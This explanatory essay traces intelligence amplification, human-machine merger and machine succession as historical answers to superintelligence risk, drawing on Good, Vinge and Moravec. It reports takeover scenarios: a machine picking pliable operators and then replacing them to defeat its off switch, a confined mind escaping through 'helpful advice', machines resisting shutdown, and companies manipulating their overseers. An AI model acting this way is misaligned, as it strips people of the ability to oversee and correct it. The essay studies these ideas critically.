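# Intelligence amplification, human-machine merger and machine succession as answers to the danger of superintelligence

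## What danger were enhancement, merger and succession meant to answer?

Intelligence amplification, human-machine merger and machine succession are three answers to the danger that machines might come to think better than people and take control of the world from them. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Most researchers who work on the danger today try to build aligned AI, whose goals and conduct fit what people want and which the early literature called "Friendly AI". The three older answers avoid that task. Intelligence amplification (IA) raises what people can think and do, through tools, networks, interfaces or biology, instead of building a separate artificial mind. Merger joins human brains and AI so closely that they act as one mind. In succession, machines replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, which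 supporters see as inheritance.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the name Singularity to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he proposed intelligence amplification (IA) as a second route to that point, alongside AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to surpass humanity and accepted them as its heirs. His book *Mind Children* (1988) is an early statement of that view. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, expects people to merge with AI. He also writes of a Singularity, but he means the period of merger, which he dates to 2045.

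Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. The remark appears in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), written for the forum Less Wrong. Turing reached that conclusion after describing how intelligent computers might learn and improve their abilities. The British mathematician and statistician I. J. Good based the argument on a more specific step, in which machines design better machines.

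### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human engineer. It could design machines better than itself, which could in turn design better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vinge later quoted.

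That proviso is strange because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and so trust its advice before they had any means of control. This would work only if the machine were already docile, and the passage includes no explanation of what would make it so.

Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had described the route in plainer terms. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want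 to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, which would keep the explosion going without making the machine less selfish.

Even if machines become better than us at designing machines, a runaway follows only if each gain in ability keeps leading to further gains of similar size. If every generation designs a successor 10 per cent more able than itself, ability doubles about every seven generations, without limit. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, ability never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, reports the computer scientist Drew McDermott's objection that nobody has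 a good example of an algorithm that can be improved endlessly.

The danger remains even if much of this doubt is justified. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that machines could gain an advantage over people without being much more intelligent, because they can copy themselves quickly and might coordinate better. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so even a machine that is indifferent to people has reason to take resources they need and to stop them from turning it off.

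By 1970 Good had worked out why the off switch might fail. In a passage that lukeprog reprints, the machine recommends whom to appoint as its operators and that they be paid well, and it selects older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it replaces them with robots. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

### Intelligence amplification before it had anything to do with the danger

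While Good was writing about ultraintelligent machines, other researchers were developing intelligence amplification because they thought the world's problems had become too hard for people to solve unaided.

The name "intelligence amplification" comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) observed that intelligence tests find few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200, so he thought it unwise to wait for a genius to solve civilisation's problems. He thought trying to breed one would also be a mistake. The Romans may well have thought of breeding stronger slaves for heavy work, but the real advance was the steam engine, which lets a small effort at the controls release a large amount of power. Ashby wanted a device that did the same for intelligence, which he took to be the power to select the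 right answer from many possible ones.

Ashby's everyday example is a telephone call. Someone who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, which is a selection of one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number in a directory with 50,000 others, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The small selection has led to a much larger one. In his grander example, people would set conditions and a machine would search for a form of social organisation that met them. The conditions were fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. This is closer to Good's machine than to what later writers mean by IA. It also has a familiar weakness, because a society could meet all three conditions and still be hateful in ways nobody had thought to list.

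The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, kept the person as part of the system. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the figures comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. A computer could do the calculations and leave him to interpret the results.

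In Licklider's partnership with computers, people set the goals and judge the results, "at least in the early years". To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, with symbiosis as an interim stage. He wrote that people might have 15 years to use the symbiosis, or 10, or 500.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined augmentation as an increase in a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In his example, an architect uses a computer to lay out a building on a steep hillside. The architect asks whether glare from the windows might blind drivers on the road above, and the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on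 midsummer mornings. Engelbart borrowed Ashby's term but did not intend to raise anybody's native intelligence. He attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system of a trained person with language, methods and tools.

Later writers wanted to intervene inside the body, through enhancement or brain-computer interfaces. Enhancement is the form of IA that changes a person's own brain or genes to raise ability. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. BCIs appeal partly because they might ease a limit that Licklider had already noted when he called people "noisy, narrow-band devices". Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel carries per second, and speech, typing and reading are slow compared with the traffic between computers.

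### Seven responses, and what each one denies

Good's argument implies a threat to humanity only when combined with several further premises about who builds the machine, what goals it has and what happens to people. Enhancement, merger and succession are each based on rejecting one of these premises.

| Response | Premise of the danger that it denies |
|---|---|
| Refrain from building the machine | Somebody will build a superintelligence |
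| Confine it | It will be able to act on the world |
| Give it rules | It will be free to do whatever serves its goals |
| Give it good goals | Its goals will conflict with people's |
| Raise people to its level | People will stay as they are while machines improve |
| Join with it | The superintelligence will be someone else |
| Accept it as heir | Being replaced is a loss |

The oldest answer is to refrain from building such machines. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler proposed that people destroy every machine. But restraint works only if everyone agrees to it. In a 1966 argument included in lukeprog's timeline, Cade expected that any nation led by a superhuman machine would dominate the others, so some government would eventually build one. Restraint itself seemed dangerous to Good, whose 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent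 machine early.

Cade also saw the problem with confinement. A machine given only limited data gives poor advice on national policy, while one given everything ends up running the nation. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, was more hopeful. According to Vinge, he held that rules or physical confinement would let people safely examine and use a superhuman machine's results.

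The best-known fictional counterexample to controlling machines with rules had already appeared in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947). Its robots follow a directive to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They carry it out by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

Good's own answer was to choose the machines' goals. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings", and the idea of aligned AI descends from this proposal. That aim is hard to define. Sotala and Yampolskiy relay a warning that moral philosophy has found no satisfactory formal statement of human values. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to supply.

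All four of these responses leave people as they are and try to do something about the machine. The other three, enhancement, merger and succession, do not depend on restraining it.

Raising people to the machine's level makes sense as a defence only if people can keep pace. With tools like Engelbart's, most of the improvement comes from better computers while the user's brain stays the same, so the human share of the work may shrink as the system gets better. Changing the brain itself avoids that problem, but enhanced people might then build the superintelligence themselves, a possibility Good mentioned in passing in 1962. He wrote that if machine intelligence did turn out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women", and that the ceiling might last only until these bred geniuses attacked the problem. In that case, enhancement would help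 as a defence only if it also made people better at controlling what they built.

Merger removes the gap between the person and the machine. A person might merge through a BCI with enough bandwidth, or through mind uploading (also called whole brain emulation), which copies a brain's workings into a computer so that the mind runs there. If we are the superintelligence, there is no outsider to fear. This holds only if the merged mind still wants what the person wanted, so the question about the machine's goals becomes a question about the merged mind's goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy also insist that a proposal must ensure that most AI systems, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do great harm, and one person's successful merger does not restrain an AI that somebody else has built. They still list merging with machines among the most promising proposals for the medium term.

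Succession differs from the other two answers because its supporters can accept all of Good's forecast, including the end of human control, and dispute only that this would be a bad outcome. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis has argued that the fate of one planet hardly matters on a cosmic scale, and that machines more intelligent than people in every way should replace them. This view treats intelligence as the measure of worth. Bostrom has replied that a civilisation of highly intelligent beings might not be conscious, or might have no place for humour, love, friendship or most other things people value.

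Good had considered the first of those possibilities in 1970. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that a society of unconscious machines would carry on in a complex and interesting manner, with no one there to be interested. He put the value of such a world at zero, and the value of many past human societies, in which most people had lived in misery and a few in luxury, below zero.

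## Did Vernor Vinge think amplifying human intelligence was safer than AI?

When Vinge proposed intelligence amplification (IA) in 1993, he hoped to show that it was safer than AI, but he admitted in the same essay that he had not managed to. He wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He arrived at IA by first arguing that people could neither prevent superintelligence nor contain it, and then asking what they could still influence.

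### Why prevention and confinement would fail

Vinge acknowledged that the Singularity might never come. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, a minority estimated that the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the human brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, which could make the brain ten billion times as powerful as those computers. If so, hardware might stop improving long before machines caught up. But if superintelligence is possible, he thought, somebody will build it, even if every government understands the danger and is terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so anyone who forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

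That explains why one country will not stop alone, but it is less clear why governments that all feared the result could not stop together, especially as Vinge thought that whoever built the machine first would be unable to control it. He wrote that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He gave Marshall a better answer in *time will tell*, an interview that followed his 2011 novel *The Children of the Sky*. He thought only nuclear war or a comparable disaster could stop progress in computing, because every small improvement helps so much with almost everything people do. If he was right, there is no obvious last step that governments could agree not to take.

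Drexler's plan for confinement did not persuade Vinge either. He asks the reader to imagine being imprisoned at home, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of subjective time, he says, the prisoner could surely find some "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner would be just over five minutes for the masters.

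Extra time to think does not give the prisoner extra information, and the masters control how often they reply. If they answered once a day, the prisoner would wait about 2,700 years between messages. But people would build such a machine for its advice, and they would struggle to check a plan that had taken it centuries to work out. They could be sure of their safety only by ignoring the advice. A prisoner that merely thinks fast is also the easier case. Vinge called a human-level mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, and he doubted that speed alone could produce one, because a thousand years of a dog's thoughts might contain no human insight.

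Vinge also doubted that built-in rules, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, would solve the problem. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, and that competition would then favour the dangerous one. He regretted this, because he found Asimov's dream wonderful. A willing servant with a thousand times a person's abilities could grant that person's every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free.

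This argument assumes that making a system safe always makes it considerably less capable. It also applies to IA, although Vinge did not say so in 1993. If a human partner slows a system down, a competitor gains by leaving the human out. Vinge also did not seriously consider Good's proposal to give the machine good aims of its own, which would make external restraints unnecessary. He came closest in a remark about minds designed from scratch, while explaining what might be wrong with IA.

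Vinge thought that if all these defences failed, human extinction was possible and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He drew a comparison with the way people treat animals. A world of superintelligences would still have work for minds of about human ability, and some of these might do nothing except process signals. Others might seem very human but have a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. These minds might be the nearest thing to human beings left.

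Even so, people would start the process, and Vinge thought they had some freedom to choose the starting conditions. He suggested starting with intelligence amplification. But he compared the process to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, and warned that nobody could be certain which push was right.

### Why he thought IA was the easier road

Vinge thought it very likely that intelligence amplification (IA) was "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in people. He supposed that an AI researcher must work out what human beings are and then build a machine that is all of that, while an IA researcher can start from a working mind. He thought amplification had already begun, since anything that helps people find information or pass it on raises their effective intelligence. In his view, a person with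 a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He did not want less money for AI research, because he expected discoveries in each field to help the other.

The argument is weaker if researchers can build an intelligent machine without first understanding a mind. Vinge imagined this elsewhere in the essay, where astonished researchers protest that their earlier models were catatonic and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". That is closer to how developers now make AI systems. They train large models, which often gain abilities the developers did not predict, and study afterwards how the models work.

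Most of the projects he suggested needed only a computer science department. One concerned hill climbing, in which a program searches for the best solution by making small changes and keeping those that help. Such a program can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, even when better ones exist. Vinge wanted displays and controls that would let a person's intuition guide the search. He also wanted artists and computers to work as real partners, and decision-support programs that users could guide as well as consult. He suggested portable interfaces so that people could use computers away from a desk, but noted that commercial interest already ensured plenty of work on them.

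Vinge proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, which he hoped would encourage research on intelligence amplification just as computer entrants had encouraged AI. In notes from 2003, included in the 2013 reprint of his essay, *Technological Singularity*, he mentions that Garry Kasparov had since developed such matches under the name "advanced chess". He had also gone back to Good's 1965 paper and found the same proposal there, along with the idea that a partnership of people and machines might come before the ultraintelligent machine.

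Other projects connected people to one another. Vinge thought software on a local network could turn a committee into something like a single organism, with rules that drew on each member's expertise and kept egos out of the way. He meant this for working teams and warned against it in politics, where it would enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules. The largest project was the internet. He pointed out that computer systems already depended on the advice administrators gave each other on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He thought the internet was progressing so quickly that it might bring on the Singularity before anything else did.

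Only the last few projects went inside the body. Artificial limbs connected to the nerves were a practical first step. A direct link to the brain also seemed feasible at low bandwidth, because people learn so flexibly that the electrodes might not need to reach exactly the right neurons. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry 10,000 times as much, about 1 megabit per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision, and scientists would have to know the fine structure of the visual system.

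The optic nerve carries signals into the brain, so tapping it would do little to speed up what a person could send out. The brain also already uses it for sight. Vinge thought that adding a new high-bandwidth path would be "vastly more intractable", because a grid of receivers would be no use to a brain that had not developed with it. He therefore suggested putting the grid into animal embryos, so that their brains could develop around it. He expected no success in the first years.

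It is hard to accept Vinge's "much easier" as a description of all these projects. The easy ones improve the tools people use and leave the brain as it is. The ones that might give a single person a superhuman mind depend on brain science that nobody had in 1993, and the most ambitious would have to begin before birth. Vinge's claim is more plausible for the internet, where the superhuman intelligence would be millions of ordinary people and their computers acting together.

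### The hope that failed

After this list, Vinge writes that he had hoped the discussion would turn up some clearly safer approaches, since IA lets people take part in the change. But he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options, and some of them looked frightening to him from the start.

One of Vinge's informal readers had pointed out that IA for individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge (1993) made the same criticism himself in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly altered version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. He worried that IA would amplify a tendency to treat competition as deadly, which people learned over millions of years of evolution, even though losers today can often copy the winners' methods or join their businesses. He thought a mind designed from scratch might be much more benign than one with a core "based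 on fang and talon".

He put this cautiously, and he gave no reason to expect that designers would produce a kind machine. But the remark removes the most natural reason for preferring IA, that people can trust a human mind because it is human. The wider dispute about inherited human drives has continued since. In the original essay, Vinge added that some people would see a nightmare even in the most egalitarian outcome, in which the internet wakes up together with all mankind.

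Vinge was therefore confident that IA was easier than AI and that it let people take part, but he did not claim that it was safer. People often treat these claims as one, but neither of the first two supports the third very well. If IA is easy, it is easy for a secret military programme as well as for a careful laboratory, although it might also put more capable people in charge before a dangerous AI arrives. People who take part gain some influence, but everyone else would have to live alongside minds far more powerful than their own, which is what makes superintelligent machines frightening.

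### Humans as their own successors

Vinge then asked what people should want if they could have anything. He answered that humans should become their own successors, so that their memory of where they came from would temper the injustice he assumed would follow. He hoped that people who stayed as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves", though the real masters would be the people who had changed.

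Even in this best case, Vinge doubted that the successors would be the same people. He argued that a mind that never grows cannot live forever in any interesting sense, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape playing over and over. A mind that kept growing would come to contain everything the original was and vastly more, and he wondered what "fellow-feeling" it could have for the mind it had once been.

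Vinge returned to the point in 1998, when he told the writer Damien Broderick that he could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but that to live for a million he would have to become something much greater, which he did not object to. In the same discussion, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, considered a gentler form of immortality, in which a person is uploaded and then runs on a faster clock. That would preserve the person but give only weak superhumanity, and the uploaded mind itself would not become much greater. Apparently, an enlarged person can either remain recognisable or become strongly superhuman, and Vinge had no method for doing both.

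Strongly superhuman minds would probably exchange information at very different bandwidths, some far higher than those of speech or writing. Parts of a self could then be copied or merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) offered two comforting models for such a world. Bacteria swap genes across a vast range of types, so a losing strain often contributes to later solutions. When companies compete, few people die, and what the losers knew can survive. If the boundaries between minds became as easy to cross, competition might stop being a matter of life and death. He conceded that the same change would undermine the idea of a persistent self, which for most people is the bedrock of existence.

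Amplifying a person's intelligence is reassuring only if the enlarged mind keeps that person's aims. In 1993 Vinge thought that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost, but he did not say the same of loyalty or affection. An enlarged mind could remember its old friends perfectly and no longer care about them.

### Whether his preference grew stronger

In later years Vinge put increasing weight on the speed of the change. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) is an online debate, organised by the economist Robin Hanson, in which Vinge replied to comments on his idea. He expected the transition to be extremely fast but hoped for a slow one, because a slow one would be "ever so much safer".

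Vinge called a slow transition to superintelligence a soft takeoff and a fast one a hard takeoff. In his 2003 notes, a hard takeoff takes a few hundred hours and a soft one takes several decades, perhaps more than a century. His worst case was an arms race between two states, each with its own secret project. The equivalent of decades of spying might take place in the last few hours, until people surrendered all judgement to some very destructive goal.

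Vinge did not think IA guaranteed a soft takeoff. In his September 1998 message he agreed that IA might develop slowly, but he thought it could be explosive once it happened, and that it might emerge from research that had not seemed relevant to the public. He also ranked the possible futures by likelihood, while calling the exercise "really foolish". He put a very hard takeoff through huge numbers of small networked processors first. His second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complex software. IA, which he had called the easier road five years earlier, tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its technology as a single organism.

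Vinge made his fullest case for IA as a safety measure in 2005. In April, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told computing professionals that a soft takeoff might leave time to plan and to build good relations with the new minds. In September, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained how IA might help make the takeoff soft. He said that thousands of researchers were already working on IA, many without thinking about the Singularity. IA might let researchers keep up as events accelerated, which might not slow anything down but could leave room for some thought and control. Together with the internet, it could also let very large numbers of thoughtful people watch what was happening and give advice.

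Vinge then presented the opposing argument of his friend Mike Gannis, that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and that designed machines could be much less destructive. Gannis joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge rejected the joke but accepted the rest as a valid objection that any analysis of IA should include.

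To reduce the danger, Vinge wanted governments and others to strongly encourage public research on IA, since nobody could ban secret military research, and he wanted as many people as possible to benefit from it. These measures would help with the sinister elite by spreading the new abilities more widely, but they would not make anyone less aggressive. Vinge answered that humanity as a whole is already wiser than any individual, so a larger group should make better decisions. He hoped this would also be true of people with much greater powers, but he offered no evidence for it.

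Vinge said more about elites in a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, after Vinge's death. He would find it very unsettling, though not necessarily a disaster, if one part of society absorbed immense changes and moved away from the rest. He thought people who were becoming more intelligent along with their machines would "probably be more benign than most elite factions in the past", but did not say why. He put more trust in the hundreds of millions of people then on the internet. He thought nearly all of them were people of goodwill and that their combined wisdom exceeded that of any elite. This was partly why he opposed suppressing research, which he thought leaves a technology with the military and other elites and leaves the planning to self-appointed experts.

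In notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) was less confident about IA than the many enthusiasts who, he said, saw it as "a safe and comforting path". They reasoned that if people kept becoming more intelligent, they would find the Singularity no harder to understand than earlier technological revolutions. Vinge replied that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded". But he thought IA could also come gradually, and he found that prospect hopeful.

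Vinge spoke most warmly of IA in his interview with Marshall, where he called both it and the internet route "very attractive". He said the great virtue of the routes that involve people was that they gave humanity a way to guide the transition and ensure that both physical humans and humanlike minds survived. When he mentioned the objection about humanity's evolutionary heritage, he no longer called it valid, and said instead that people have a lot of potential for moral improvement. Yet he also said that his overall opinion had not changed very much over the years.

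Vinge had always liked that intelligence amplification (IA) lets people take part, and he came to speak of it more warmly and with fewer reservations. In 1993 he saw no clear safety advantage in it, but he later hoped for one if the change was slow and widely shared. Part of this apparent shift comes from a change in what he counted as IA. In 1993 he included computer networks, but in later talks he treated humanity plus the internet as a separate route and often seemed to prefer it. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview in Reason, he called the interactions between people, networks, computers and databases the most intriguing trend of recent years, and said he could not guarantee a pleasant outcome.

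Vinge never expected IA to keep people ahead of machines for good. When Marshall asked him why superintelligent people could not shut the machines down whenever they began to catch up, Vinge thought this might be possible but very difficult, since minds can probably run on materials other than brains, and some of those would allow much faster and larger minds. In the 2010 notes he says biological life "doesn't have legs" in this contest, although people and their first enhancements might keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them. He suggested that machines might later want to keep ordinary humans around as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster.

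Hans Moravec had been less troubled from the beginning. Vinge told Orban that he and Moravec first met in 1982 at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon, where Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel. Moravec, who said he intended to "ride that curve," agreed with everything except the word, because he thought the change would seem smooth and intelligible to anyone who took part in it.

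## Why did Hans Moravec accept that machines would succeed humanity?

Moravec accepted that machines would take over mainly because he thought intelligent machines would arrive whatever anyone did, and because he regarded them as humanity's children. But he accepted it only for the long run. For the first decades after robots reached human ability, he wanted them strictly controlled, and he worked out a legal scheme that would keep them serving people and paying for everyone's retirement.

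### Forty years to a human-level robot

Moravec spent most of the 1970s trying to get a robot to cross a room. By 1979 he had one that reached its goal three times out of four, although it needed five hours to travel 90 feet. In the preface to his book *Robot* (1998), he recalled a disagreement at Stanford with John McCarthy, who had founded the AI laboratory there and thought existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec's work on vision persuaded him that computers needed to be more powerful. Matching the views from a robot's two eyes took the laboratory's computer hours, and human vision does far more every tenth of a second.

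In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. He began with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. He compared it with computer vision programs that also detect edges and movement, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to keep up. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave ten trillion per second. A year later, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) equated that with a million personal computers. Computing power was growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so a single personal computer would be a million times faster in forty years, or around 2034.

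He expected robots to use this power in four stages, each roughly matching a kind of animal. The figures below come from the 1994 essay.

| Years | Million instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finds its way around and handles ordinary objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Tries out actions in a simulated world first |
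| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasons about what it simulates |

A robot of the last kind could accept an instruction as general as "make a smarter robot". From then on robots would design their own successors, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

Moravec's predicted date for human-level machines moved later over time. In 1978 he thought a crash programme linking millions of microprocessors might succeed in ten years. In 1988 he expected a $10,000 computer to reach human-level performance in forty years, and in 1998 he expected the same of a $1,000 computer, again in forty years. McCarthy read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication and called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", but complained that Moravec did not admit how much of the case for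 tiny computers was wishful thinking.

In an email exchange with Moravec (Moravec and Hanson 1998), Robin Hanson questioned the link between hardware and AI progress. If the speed of the typical researcher's computer determines how fast AI advances, he asked, why not fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers? The leading AI companies now spend more on computing than on people, so the idea sounds less absurd than it did then.

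Moravec's hardware forecast has held up better than his account of how machines would become intelligent. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s, and a good graphics card now performs well over ten trillion calculations per second. But he expected reasoning programs to remain cut off from the everyday world until robots had learned to see and move in it. Instead, language models learned a great deal about that world from text, and they can write, program and prove theorems while robots that do general housework are still rare.

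### Children of the mind

In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that people inherit both genes and culture, and that culture increasingly exists outside human bodies, in libraries and computers. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he wrote, culture could continue without people or their DNA, a change he called a "genetic takeover". The human race would be gone, "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he denied that this would be oblivion.

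Moravec's argument depends on what a person most wants to survive. He identified with the mind and what it had learned, and he found it devastating that so much of this is lost when the body dies, while the genes survive in relatives. Someone who thinks this way may see a machine that preserves human knowledge as a closer heir than a distant biological descendant who has forgotten it.

Moravec conceded in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, that robots could quickly "displace us from existence". This alarmed him less than it did others because he saw the robots as "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

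Moravec gave further reasons to the science fiction writer Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile. He said that sooner or later humans would face a meteor, a disease or an unstable sun that they could not survive, and that only radically changed beings would get through it. He thought people's Stone Age brains were badly suited to modern cities. He was also bored with the human condition, and asked whether anybody really wanted thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera".

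None of this shows that people must disappear. A civilisation that fears meteors could build machines to deflect them, and Moravec expected robots to control the asteroids that threatened Earth. So he relied heavily on the claim that succession was inevitable. He told Platt that people like him were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", with hardly any influence on the course of technology. Yet in the same interview he said that designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. If the design matters that much, people have more influence than he claimed, and they can at least try to choose which successors they get, or how long to wait for them.

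### A retirement paid for by robots

Moravec's short-run plan addressed the loss of wages. If robots did all the productive work, people would have no earnings to spend and companies' goods would go unsold. Shareholders would still receive dividends, but he thought the majority would vote to change such a system. James Albus, head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec preferred to pay people out of corporate taxes through the Social Security system, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth.

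In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec told Dike Blair that, despite his "free-market reflexes", redistribution was the only answer because no incentive would enable people to compete with the machines. He did not expect idleness to harm people. He said that hunter-gatherers in a good climate got several days' food from an afternoon's work, and that most citizens of the rich Gulf states seemed content to live on oil money and foreign labour.

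Robots would have no vote in this society, and the main job of human voters would be to protect their pensions. Moravec had few qualms about keeping even greatly superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because designers could build robots that enjoyed it.

Voters' strongest control would be the laws built into the companies' machines. In each automated company, powerful reasoning modules would make the plans, but much simpler conditioning modules would determine which outcomes the company sought. People would write an elaborate version of Asimov's laws into the conditioning modules. These laws might include the whole of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions, and weights to settle conflicts between them. Moravec thought such companies would not be inclined to cheat, though they might interpret the law creatively and would need a period of tuning.

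Moravec also planned for the possibility that an accident or human malice would produce a rogue company. "Police" clauses would make the law-abiding companies withhold their services from it or use force against it. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and break up any company that grew too large.

This partly answers Vinge, who had argued that competition would favour machines without such restraints. Under Moravec's scheme, an unrestrained company would have to compete with all the others at once. But that protects people only if the others obey the law and are together stronger than the unrestrained company. Any flaw in the shared laws would also affect the companies acting as police.

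A bigger problem is that, by Moravec's own account, companies would learn to manipulate the people who were supposed to control them. Companies would survive by pleasing human customers, so they would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle nudges, as adults redirect toddlers. These customers are also the voters who set taxes and laws, and Moravec did not explain how they could supervise companies that could steer them this well. They could not tax freely either, since he expected companies to leave any community that asked for too much.

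Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that broke the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it.

### Exile for the enhanced

Enhanced people worried Moravec more than robot companies did, because enhanced people would have no laws built into them. In 1999 he argued that they would be less trustworthy than robots. He thought a ban on radical enhancement would fail because some people would transform themselves in secret, which could lead to ugly confrontations when others found out. But without restrictions, he thought, transformed people of enormous power might trample the planet, perhaps by accident.

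Moravec's compromise let people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal standing as a human being, along with their income, their vote, the protection of the corporate police and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money to set up a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom there. Moravec thought voters might let emigrants leave one copy of themselves behind as a hedge, modified to prefer staying.

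Vinge hoped that people would become their own successors. Moravec's proposed law would allow this only away from Earth. Those who stayed would have agreed to remain weaker than both the emigrants and the machines, so if the controls on the robot companies failed, the people best able to resist would already have left.

Companies would have their own reasons to go into space, because their research would require large, dangerous facilities that high taxes would discourage on Earth. A small "seed" colony could land on an asteroid and build the rest from local materials. Moravec told Platt that if the parent company then went out of business, its research division would remain in space with nobody in charge, and the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

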